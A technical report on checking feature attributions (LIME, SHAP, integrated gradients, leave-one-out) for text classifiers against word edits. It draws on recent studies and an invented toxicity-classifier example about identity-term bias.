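An edit is most useful when it tests a claim made beforehand. Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin but the ending is superb" a probability of 0.92 for "positive", and LIME gives "superb" a coefficient of +0.48, the highest in the sentence. If "superb" supports the prediction, replacing it with a neutral word should lower that probability.

| Edit | Output |
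|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| "superb" becomes "long" | 0.40 |
| "superb" becomes "awful" | 0.04 |
| "ending" becomes "finale" | 0.91 |
| "thin" becomes "dull" | 0.45 |

The first edit lowers the output by 0.52, which supports LIME's explanation. This is close to LIME's coefficient of 0.48 only by coincidence, because the coefficient averages the word's effect over many shortened copies of the sentence, while the edit measures one change in the complete sentence. The two can differ greatly, as they did for "bad" in "not bad". A large mismatch is a reason to look for words whose effects depend on each other before concluding that LIME's explanation is wrong.

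Changing "superb" to "awful" both removes praise and adds criticism, and it lowers the output by 0.88. The neutral edit suggests that losing the praise accounts for about 0.52 of that fall and that the other 0.36 depends on the new word. "Long" is not perfectly neutral, so trying several replacements is safer than relying on one. Rewriting the whole sentence, as Polyjuice often does, makes it even harder to isolate the effect of any single word.

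The change from "ending" to "finale" is a control. If it had also lowered the output to 0.40, the classifier would be sensitive to almost any change, and the result for "superb" would be weak evidence about that word in particular.

The last edit also turns the label negative, even though it leaves "superb" in place. The positive prediction therefore depended on both strong praise for the ending and only mild criticism of the plot. Someone who stopped after the first flip might have reported "superb" as the cause of the prediction. That flip shows that the prediction depends on the word when everything else stays the same, but it does not rule out the influence of other words.

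A word may be important even if removing or replacing it does not flip the label, because another word may be enough on its own, as with "superb" and "moving". Replacing both words would reveal this. Recording the probability as well as the label also helps, since a fall from 0.92 to 0.55 is a large effect even though the label stays the same.

A failed search for a flip is even weaker evidence. On SST-2, HotFlip and CLOSS could each change at most 30% of the tokens. CLOSS flipped 96% of the sentences and HotFlip 63%, so CLOSS succeeded where HotFlip failed on at least 33% of the sentences. A user with only HotFlip might have concluded that those predictions were robust.

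### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such questions cannot be answered reliably from attribution scores alone, without any edits, if the attribution method is both complete and linear. These methods include SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the best known.

Completeness, already described for integrated gradients, means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity, in their sense, requires that when a model's output is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

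The difficulty appears even with a single feature. Completeness alone then fixes the score, as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Here are two invented models, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Value of the feature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Output of model B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The feature's score is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 for both models. Yet raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the output of A and decreases that of B, so the models cannot be told apart from the score alone. Conversely, two models that behave identically near the input get different scores if their outputs at the baseline differ.

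Bilodeau and colleagues show that this is always possible if the class of models is rich enough, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both. They then consider a user who looks at a score and decides between two possible behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when the first is present. Both refer to the least favourable model. The theorem states that

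specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and always choosing the second behaviour gives 0 and 1. Both pairs sum to 1, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

The theorem shows that such scores alone do not justify a conclusion about how the model would respond to a change, not that the scores are wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, a conclusion the scores alone do not justify. Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both requirements.

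The bad cases in the worst-case result can be common. For one family of very simple models, the researchers prove that the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test, both at telling whether a feature should go up or down and at detecting whether the output depended on it. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

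None of these experiments used text, and the theorem does not automatically apply to words. It assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. Embeddings vary continuously, so the theorem can apply to integrated gradients, but it then concerns changes to an embedding's coordinates, not swaps of whole words. When SHAP treats each word as present or absent, each feature has only two values, so the assumption fails.

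A similar ambiguity still arises with words. The classifier that needs only one of "superb" and "moving" outputs 0.05, 0.99 and 0.99 when a review contains neither, one or both of them. A second classifier might output 0.05, 0.52 and 0.99. SHAP gives each word a score of 0.47 in both classifiers. Running each classifier once more, with "superb" deleted from the full review, is enough to tell them apart, because the first classifier's output stays the same while the second's falls by 0.47.

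### What direct queries cost

Running the model on altered inputs avoids the problem because the question is about those outputs. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many runs a guarantee takes. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε. Suppose also that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature. With n random queries, the user never reports a dependence that is absent, and detects a real one with a probability of at least

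1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 0.92. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Questions about words often take less computation to answer, because there is only one way to delete a word. Checking whether a deletion flips the label takes one extra run of the classifier. For a text with 44 distinct words, deleting each word on its own takes 44 runs, every pair 946 and every set of three 13,244. Replacements take more runs, since each word has many possible substitutes.

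Attribution scores can still help a user choose which of these runs to make. If "superb" and "moving" rank highest, the user might try deleting both together, a test they would miss by going through the words one at a time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) assigns scores to groups of features. It proves that single-feature scores fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that group scores can succeed. A method of that kind could give "not bad" one score as a phrase, but it would first have to identify the two words as a group.

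## Agreement between methods compared with measured effects in language models

Researchers can measure a word's effect on a classifier's output by removing or replacing the word. These measurements can test whether agreement between explanation methods is a sign that their explanations are correct. If several methods agree on a ranking of words because it is correct, the ranking should match the measured effects.

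Many comparisons of explanation methods do not measure effects in the model. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared integrated gradients, attention rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier and judged integrated gradients the most reliable. Kancharla assessed faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction, so the result is mostly about plausibility. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did measure effects inside a language model.

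### Three similar rankings of internal features

The study used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and the film-review sentences in SST-2. It scored internal features instead of words. These features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a language model's internal numbers as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable pattern. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and the study read their values at the last token of each sentence. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal numbers, predicted sentiment from these features. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input all explained the probe's output.

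One of Xie and Al-Moubayed's two probes was linear. The three methods must give the same scores for a linear probe, because each multiplies a feature's weight by the feature's difference from its baseline value. They treat the perfect correlation as a check on their software, not as evidence that the scores are right.

The methods can differ on the other probe, a small neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each method's scores over 2,000 sentences and ranked 116 features by the size of the average. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.80 for integrated gradients and gradient × input, 0.62 for integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 for SHAP and gradient × input.

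They then amplified one feature at a time at the last token, ran the rest of GPT-2, and recorded how much the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful" changed. The table compares this change with the scores from the neural probe.

| Method | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
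| Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the size correlations of SHAP and integrated gradients were significant.

The measured effects can explain only a little of the agreement between methods. If two methods each correlated with the effects at 0.28 and had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at roughly 0.28 × 0.28, or 0.08. SHAP and integrated gradients correlated at 0.62, so they must have had something else in common.

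### What the methods shared

The scores from all three methods explain the output of the same probe, while the measurements concern GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison because they wanted to know which features matter to the language model. But a feature can help a probe predict sentiment without affecting GPT-2's next word, so all three methods could describe the probe correctly and still match the measured effects poorly. Measuring the probe's output after each change would separate errors in the methods from differences between the probe and GPT-2.

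The methods also took their baseline from the same 100 background sentences. For the linear probe, a feature's averaged score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in those 100. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero and its sign should depend largely on chance. For example, if a feature has a weight of +2 and a mean of 0.48 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.50 in the background sentences, its averaged score is −0.04, even though increasing the feature always raises the probe's output.

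This probably explains much of the three methods' failure to predict the direction of the effect. The linear probe's raw weights, which leave out that difference, correlated with the direction at 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the three methods. A chance imbalance in the background sentences would also shift all three methods the same way, raising their agreement.

Averaging matters less for a local explanation, which concerns a single sentence. Xie and Al-Moubayed also computed SHAP scores for each of 100 sentences and switched off features one at a time. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores' average correlation with the size of the effect was 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural one, and with its direction 0.14 and 0.09. They emphasise that single-sentence scores predicted direction better than averaged scores, whose correlations were −0.31 and −0.44. Most of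 this large gap comes from the negative correlations of the averaged scores.

These single-sentence results are the closest to this report's question, but for the neural probe they cover only SHAP, so they don't show whether scores are more accurate for sentences on which several methods agree. The experiment also used only one layer of a 2019 model, and internal features can behave differently from words. Still, its averaged results are a clear case of methods agreeing much better with one another than with a measured effect.

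### Inserted and deleted sentiment

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. Some sentences contained exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and they deleted that word. They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to sentences that contained no listed word. They then tested whether the scores ranked the features that had changed above randomly chosen ones.

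SHAP's AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging the scores from all three methods gave similar AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.509. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.

Their design allows another explanation. The inserted word always came just before the final full stop, where they read the features, whereas a deleted word could have been anywhere in the sentence. The insertion also added a whole clause. Inserting and deleting the same word at the same place would remove both differences.

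The edits also show how noisy the measured effects are. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions. When a measure misses a known change this often, any method, even a perfect one, will correlate less strongly with it.

### Word-level methods on small decision models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested explanations based on words instead of internal features. The audit covered five decision models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, of a kind that people now use as classifiers. These models take a text and a question with fixed options, and return a probability for each option without writing any text.

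The most detailed comparison used the smallest model, Tev1-0.8B, and 100 inputs, which were either sentence pairs from e-SNLI or invented emergency-department notes. Delaunay compared leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and a version of KernelSHAP that explains the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability p.

The table gives the results for the three-way classification of sentence pairs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency come from ERASER. The deletion score is the average probability as words are removed one by one, starting with the top-ranked, so lower is better. The insertion score is the average probability as words are added to an empty text in the same order, so higher is better. For correctly classified pairs, the last column gives the share of top-ranked words that people had also marked.

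| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion | Marked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 | 0.591 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 | 0.575 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 | 0.565 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 | 0.565 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 | 0.216 |

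All four methods are far better than a random order, but their ranking depends on the measure. Leave-one-out ranks last on comprehensiveness and deletion, but first on insertion and on agreement with people. The three methods other than leave-one-out are within 0.006 of each other on comprehensiveness, a difference too small to matter. KernelSHAP has the best sufficiency.

The result also depended on whether Delaunay measured comprehensiveness in log-odds or probability. Across four models, the log-odds version of KernelSHAP did significantly better than the ordinary version in log-odds, but not in probability. Each version estimates effects on a particular scale, so a test in log-odds naturally favours the log-odds version.

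The method of removing words also affected the scores. When Delaunay replaced words with a mask placeholder instead of deleting them, the best comprehensiveness on the same question fell from 0.664 to 0.598, while the score for a random order rose from 0.195 to 0.297. These models had not learned what a mask means, so the placeholder probably disrupted their predictions whichever word it replaced. Sampling noise also caused some differences between rankings. On ten inputs, rankings from 512 shortened copies correlated at 0.78 to 0.86 with rankings from 1,024.

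### Rules with a known answer

Delaunay also planted rules for which the important words were known. Earlier shortcut experiments planted words in the training data, but Delaunay put the rule in the question. The question told the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The explanation methods could remove words only from the note. The table gives the share of code words that each method ranked in the top places, for cases in which the model followed the rule.

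| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 |
| Any of three words | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 |
| Both of two words | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

When either of two code words was enough to indicate an emergency, deleting one left the probability of an emergency at 0.97 or higher. Leave-one-out therefore often missed a code word, as it did for "superb" and "moving". When any one of three code words is enough, the output changes only in copies of the note that have lost all three. Many of those copies have lost most of the note, and LIME gives such short copies much less weight than KernelSHAP does, which probably explains LIME's low score.

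Under the three-word rule, leave-one-out and LIME each missed more than a third of the code words, so they could agree on one code word and both miss another.

KernelSHAP found all the words but could not show how they combined, because two code words get equal shares whether the rule requires both or either. Measuring their interaction can distinguish these cases. For two words it is

f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

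where f is the classifier's output. For the invented "not bad" classifier, this is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.9, so the words do more together than separately. For "superb" and "moving", it is 0.99 − 0.99 − 0.99 + 0.05 = −0.94, so one word makes the other redundant. In a longer text, a Shapley interaction score averages this quantity over versions with different other words present.

Delaunay computed these scores for the highest-ranked words, which took at most 64 runs of the model per text. On the probability scale, the scores recovered the two-word "either" rule in 82.1% of cases and the three-word rule in 57.1%. On the log-odds scale, they recovered the same rules in 100% and 89.3% of cases, because log-odds keep changing when the probability is already close to 1. The rule that required both words was recovered more often on the probability scale (100%) than on the log-odds scale (92%).

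Leave-one-out did better on another task. Delaunay had the Clef-Flash-9B model detect attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and checked whether the methods ranked typical attack words such as "ignore" and "system" highest. On the question that asked the model to choose between "benign" and "prompt injection", precision was 0.328 for leave-one-out, 0.228 for KernelSHAP on log-odds and 0.087 for ordinary KernelSHAP. This is weaker evidence than the code words provide, because nobody knows whether the model relied on those attack words.

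The audit's methods and main tests all work by removing words, so the comparison does not cover gradient-based methods. Another limit is that Delaunay evaluated the log-odds version he had himself introduced for these models, although it is an existing option in SHAP.

### Scores that spread credit differently

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how a method ranks the words. Two methods can produce the same ranking even if one concentrates credit on a few words and the other spreads it widely. Measures that use the size of the scores can give very different results for these two explanations.

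Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two "soft" measures for language models that generate text. Soft sufficiency keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, while soft comprehensiveness removes each token with that probability. Both measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change.

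Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36, 0.25 and 0.16. The rankings are identical, but the soft sufficiency test keeps 2.4 words on average under the first method and 1.58 under the second. The first method may get a better sufficiency score only because the test keeps more of the text.

On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 words and had a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, a new method from Huang and Chan that kept 62 words, had a higher soft sufficiency than random scores, at 0.138.

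Their correction raises every score in a text to the same power, chosen so that the average score equals a target. All methods then keep the same number of words on average. In the four-word example, taking the square root of the second set of scores turns it into the first, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

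With this correction, no method clearly led on sufficiency across Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On SST-2, random scores ranked last of nine on sufficiency for both models, but on comprehensiveness they ranked first for one model and second for the other. A method can therefore score better than random on one measure and worse on the other, even when both tests change the same number of words.

Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, it led only because of BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions whose scores were several times higher than those of the other datasets. Three methods, including raw attention and DeepLIFT, had higher averages when BoolQ was excluded. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but an average over datasets can still hide which dataset determined the result. The correction also doesn't address the lack of signs in scores between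 0 and 1.

### When the classifier is a prompted language model

A prompted language model classifies a text by following an instruction, without any training for that task. One can read the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters as its next token, or have it write out an answer with probabilities, so an explanation must specify which output it explains.

A language model can act as a different classifier depending on whether its prediction is read from the probabilities of the option letters or from its written answer. Delaunay tried both methods on Gemma4-8B. On e-SNLI, accuracy was 68.7% with option letters and 85.3% with written answers. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead classifiers that rely on word overlap, it was 81.0% with option letters and 54.0% with written answers. An explanation of the letter probabilities may therefore not apply to the answer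 a user sees.

The prompt also affects the prediction. Reordering the options changed 11.1% of Tev1-0.8B's answers but none of Clef-Flash-9B's. Asking another question in the same request changed 11.7% of Tev1-0.8B's yes-or-no answers. The instructions, options and their order should stay fixed while an explanation method changes the text, or the scores will mix the effects of changing the prompt with those of changing the text.

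Limited access to a model can rule out some methods. Huang and Chan could use gradients and attention because they ran Llama and Mistral themselves. Delaunay notes that several companies' hosted decision models return only probabilities, and he considers removing words the only workable way to explain them. Leave-one-out, LIME and KernelSHAP remain available, but all three rely on incomplete text, so they cannot check one another as well as a gradient on the full text could.

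The time an explanation takes depends on how the model answers. On the faster decision models, a SHAP explanation with 512 shortened copies took 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. With Gemma4-8B, it took about 15 seconds when the model answered with option letters and 4 to 41 minutes when it gave written answers.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Users can also prompt a language model to list the words behind its answer. This requires no gradients or shortened copies of the input, so it seems to provide the independent source of explanations that a hosted model otherwise lacks.

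Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested self-explanations from two versions of Tulu-2, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to classify a text and then name the one most important word. In a new session, they replaced that word with a placeholder and checked whether the label changed. They also found the most influential word by leave-one-out, using the same placeholder.

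On 1,000 tweets, replacing the word that the 7B model named flipped the sentiment label in 12.4% of cases, while replacing the word that leave-one-out selected flipped it in 34.2%. For the 13B model, the figures were 13.4% and 30.4%. With only two labels, the leave-one-out figure is roughly the share of tweets in which any single replacement can flip the label. Where such a word existed, the 7B model therefore named one in only about 36% of cases and the 13B model in about 44%. Tweets in which no single replacement flips the label are less informative, because a word can matter without flipping the label.

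Doi and colleagues then trained the models to name the word that leave-one-out had found. The table shows how often replacing the named word changed the label for new texts.

| Model | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7B, after training | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13B, before training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13B, after training | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

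The rate rose in five of the six comparisons. Training on one style of explanation also improved other styles, such as rewriting the text so the label would change. But a model trained this way has learned to predict leave-one-out results, so its agreement with leave-one-out is no longer independent evidence. The model has probably also learned to overlook words like "superb" and "moving", which leave-one-out misses.

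Tulu-2 is an old model, and newer models may give better explanations of their own decisions. Delaunay had a recent model, Gemma4-8B, name the words behind its decisions on emergency notes, and 52.5% of those words came from the sentences that described the decisive medical signs. With attribution scores, the share was 48% to 57% for four of the decision models. However, Gemma4-8B classified every note correctly, and a model with that much medical knowledge could name the right signs even if its explanation did not reflect how it had reached its answer. Delaunay did not remove the named words to check whether the decisions depended on them.

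*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) compares language models' explanations of text classifications with evidence from transparent linear classifiers, whose weights show which words predict each label. This comparison can reveal explanations that cite irrelevant words, but it can't establish that the language model relied on the words in its explanation, because the two models may reach the same label from different words.

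How much a self-explanation adds therefore depends on how likely the model was to name the word anyway. Suppose there is a 50% chance that LIME's top word was the most important one. If that word is "terrible", the model might name it 95% of the time when LIME is right and 90% of the time when LIME is wrong, because most people would also choose it. Agreement then raises the chance that LIME is right to only 51%. If the word is "Posting", the model might name it 10% of the time when LIME is right and 1% of the time when LIME is wrong, so agreement would raise the chance to 91%.

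These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies when a model doesn't name the word LIME picked. If the model rarely names words like "Posting", its naming a different word is almost no evidence against LIME. Deleting each of the two words separately takes two more runs and measures their effects directly.

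## One flagged comment checked step by step

In this invented example, a BERT classifier gives every comment on a website a probability of being toxic, and the site hides comments that score above 0.5. The classifier gives "As a gay man I love this town" a score of 0.82. The comment is friendly, so a moderator wants to know which words caused the mistake.

LIME ranks "gay" first, with a coefficient of +0.46, in ten runs with different random seeds. Integrated gradients also ranks "gay" first, but the attention weights are highest for "town".

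### The real fault behind the example

Toxicity classifiers can learn to treat identity terms, words that name a social group, as signs of abuse. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 finding by Dixon and colleagues that these terms are often unevenly distributed in training data.

Wang and colleagues tested whether attribution scores reveal such bias. They took comments that mentioned a race, gender or religion, replaced that word with one for another group, and measured how much the predicted label's probability changed. They correlated this change with the group word's attribution score. Among 16 versions of common methods, leave-one-out and scores based on an L2 norm did best. Versions that averaged over a token's coordinates did much worse, which they suggest is because the sign is hard to get right. This fits the sign errors on BERT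 in the experiments with planted words.

One test ran Qwen3-4B, a prompted language model, on comments about race and split its predictions into two halves by the size of the gradient for the group word. Swapping the group moved the output by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger gradients and 0.09 points in the other half. When asked whether its predictions relied on bias, the model flagged only 86 of 4,000, and swapping the group had affected those less than the rest.

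The study did not cover sexual orientation or LIME. Its average changes were far smaller than the 58-point drop from replacing "gay" with "straight" in the invented case. For BERT, the averages were 3.17 points for race, 0.66 for gender and 1.27 for religion, although a few comments can change by much more even when the average is low.

### Reading the explanations

The moderator first decides which model output to explain. The site's threshold applies to the probability of "toxic", so both LIME and integrated gradients should explain that probability and not a logit. Both should also score whole words, which means adding up the token scores for any word that BERT splits.

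The ten matching LIME runs are weaker evidence than they seem. The comment has eight distinct words, so only 255 shortened copies exist, including the empty text. A run of 5,000 samples contains all of them about 99% of the time, so ten such runs can hardly differ, though seeds matter more for longer texts. Running the classifier once on each of the 256 versions and weighting each copy as LIME would removes the sampling noise. For texts of up to twelve distinct words, this takes fewer classifier runs than one standard LIME explanation.

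LIME's fit is more informative here. R² is 0.81, but the surrogate predicts only 0.73 for the full comment, where the classifier gives 0.82. LIME ranks "man" second, with a weight of +0.42. At the default bandwidth, a simple rule produces all these numbers: the classifier outputs 0.82 for copies of the comment with both "gay" and "man", 0.18 for copies with "gay" but not "man", and 0.14 for copies without "gay". The surrogate's prediction is too low because the two words interact, as in "not bad", and together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

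For integrated gradients, the moderator uses the mask token as the baseline. A text of eight masks scores 0.10, so the word scores should add up to 0.72. With 50 steps they add up to 0.71, which is close enough. "Gay" also ranks first with a padding baseline.

The high attention weight on "town" does not contradict either result, because an attention weight does not estimate a word's effect on the output. The weight is a reason for the moderator to test "town" as well.

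### Writing the edits first

Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, warn that users may accept explanations that confirm what they already expected. Anyone who has heard of identity-term bias will find a list with "gay" at the top convincing. So before running any edits, the moderator writes down each one and what its result would mean.

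| Edit | Expectation written beforehand | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "gay" becomes "tall" | Below 0.5 if the flag depends on "gay" | 0.11 |
| "gay" becomes "straight" | Still above 0.5 if any sexual orientation triggers the flag | 0.24 |
| "gay" deleted | Below 0.5 if the flag depends on "gay" | 0.14 |
| "man" becomes "person" | Below 0.5 if the flag depends on "man" | 0.79 |
| "town" becomes "city" | Clearly lower if the flag depends on "town" | 0.81 |
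| "love" becomes "like" | Almost unchanged, as a control | 0.80 |

The moderator can conclude that the site hid this comment because the word "gay" raised the classifier's score. All three versions without that word score well below the threshold, while the other edits barely change the output. Deleting "gay" leaves an ordinary sentence, "As a man I love this town", so broken text does not explain the drop.

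The edits also correct LIME's second result. LIME gave "man" +0.42 based on copies like "As a gay I love this town", which lack a noun after "gay". Replacing "man" with "person" hardly changes the output, so the flag does not depend on "man" in particular.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The output falls by 0.71 when "tall" replaces the word, 0.68 when the word is deleted, and 0.58 when "straight" replaces it. The moderator should report these figures instead of LIME's +0.46. The version with "straight" scores 0.13 higher than the one with "tall". This may be because any mention of sexual orientation raises the score a little, but a single pair of words is too little evidence to show that.

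One comment also cannot show how the classifier treats gay people's comments in general. That requires making the same swap in many comments. Wang and colleagues found that swapping groups in a validation set was better than attribution scores at identifying fair models. It ranked the prompted language models perfectly by fairness.

Even a classifier that passes the swap test can treat groups unequally. When Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the groups swapped, the average change for race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the gap in false positive rates (the share of harmless comments flagged) between the two racial groups grew from 0.50 to 5.88 points. A swap changes only the group word, while real comments about different groups also differ in other ways.

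The edits also don't show why the classifier learned to react to "gay". Uneven training data is a likely cause, but confirming it requires looking at the training comments that contain the word.

### The same LIME score with a different result

Now suppose that LIME and integrated gradients still rank "gay" first, but the edits have little effect. The output is 0.80 when "tall" replaces "gay", 0.79 when "straight" replaces it, and 0.82 when "gay" is deleted. The moderator can no longer say that the site hid the comment because of "gay", since it would have hidden "As a tall man I love this town" too.

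LIME can still give "gay" exactly the same coefficient. Suppose the classifier outputs 0.82 if a copy contains "gay" or if it contains all of "As", "a" and "man", and 0.14 otherwise. With many samples, LIME gives "gay" +0.46, each of the other three words +0.10, and the rest almost nothing. Most shortened copies are missing at least one of those three words, so their output depends only on whether they contain "gay". Removing only "gay" from the full comment leaves the output at 0.82, because the other three words are still there.

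The surrogate's prediction for the full comment is now too high, at 0.94, whereas in the original case it was too low, at 0.73. This hints at the difference between the cases, because a surrogate tends to overshoot when one word can substitute for another and to undershoot when words have their effect only in combination.

The next edits change the other words. "As a gay resident I love this town" scores 0.81, and "As a tall resident I love this town" scores 0.13. Either "gay" or the phrase is therefore enough on its own to trigger the flag. Stopping after the first three edits would have wrongly cleared the classifier of reacting to "gay".

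### Order of work and cost

The table lists the steps in order, with the number of model runs for this comment and for a text with 44 distinct words. Each model run in integrated gradients includes a backward pass, so it takes longer than a model run in LIME.

| Step | Eight words | 44 words |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the output and the word units, and run the original text | 1 | 1 |
| Run LIME, repeat it, and compare its surrogate with the original output | 255 | 50,000 for ten seeds |
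| Run integrated gradients with a stated baseline, then with another | 100 | 100 |
| Read the attention weights for further words to test | 0 | 0 |
| Write down the edits, the control words and the expected results | 0 | 0 |
| Run the edits | 6 | About 6 |
| Report the results, including any conflicts | 0 | 0 |

The gradient size is worth adding for BERT because it did well both with planted words and in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Computing it takes one extra forward and backward pass.

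LIME takes nearly all the computation for the longer text. A user without enough computing power for LIME could delete one word at a time and then edit the words with the largest effects. This would have worked in the original case. In the altered case, deleting any single word would have changed almost nothing, so the user would have needed to delete words in pairs. That takes only 28 runs for this comment but far more for a long text.

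Control words should be similar in length and position to the word being tested, and as easy to replace with a natural alternative. Replacing "town" with "city" is a fair control for "gay", but replacing "this" with "purple" would mostly test how the classifier handles nonsense.

### What each pattern supports

| Pattern | What it supports | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and the gradient method agree, the edits change the output and the controls do not | The prediction depends on the word in this text | Try the word in other texts, at one run each |
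| LIME and the gradient method agree, but the edits change little | The word is not needed here, though it may be enough on its own | Edit it together with other high-scoring words, at one run per pair |
| LIME and the gradient method disagree | Nothing yet about which word matters | Check that both explain the same output, then edit both words, at two or more runs |
| LIME's top word changes between seeds | Nothing yet about either word | Use more samples, or edit both words |
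| The surrogate is far off for the original text | LIME's coefficients are a poor guide to this text | Measure the interaction of the top words, at up to three more runs per pair |
| Only attention highlights a word | The word is worth testing | Replace it, at one or two runs |
| The control edits change the output as much as the others | The classifier is sensitive to many small changes | Try more replacements before blaming any word |
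| Several methods highlight a word unrelated to the task | A shortcut is possible | Insert the word into other texts, at one run each |

None of these patterns shows that a method is reliable in general. Even if an edit supports LIME over integrated gradients for one comment, the result may reverse for the next.

### A protocol for conflicts and a reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement between two methods:

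1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units.
2. Compare their baselines and how they define a missing feature.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained it.

Suppose integrated gradients had ranked "man" first. The moderator might find that it explained a logit while LIME explained a probability, and rerun it on the probability. The two methods would still differ, because LIME deletes words and integrated gradients starts from a masked input. If applied strictly, the protocol would therefore almost never class a conflict between LIME and a gradient method as substantive. That is reasonable for judging the methods, but the moderator still needs to know which word caused the flag. The moderator can find out by editing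 both words, even when the protocol stops at the second step.

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attribution scores. They illustrate it with a credit model and an image classifier. The table applies the checklist to the flagged comment.

| Item | What to report | The flagged comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training context and output | BERT toxicity classifier, its training data, and the probability of "toxic" |
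| 2 | Units, grouping and display | Eight whole words with signed scores |
| 3 | Baseline | Mask token for integrated gradients, then padding |
| 4 | Meaning of a missing feature | LIME deletes the word |
| 5 | Path or sampling design | Straight path with 50 steps, and all 256 versions for LIME |
| 6 | Mathematical properties | Integrated gradients adds up to the change in output, but LIME need not |
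| 7 | Approximation, seeds and uncertainty | No sampling error for LIME, and an error of 0.01 for integrated gradients |
| 8 | Sanity checks | Repeat the explanations on a copy of BERT with random weights |
| 9 | Measures of faithfulness and stability | Results of the edits, and agreement between baselines |
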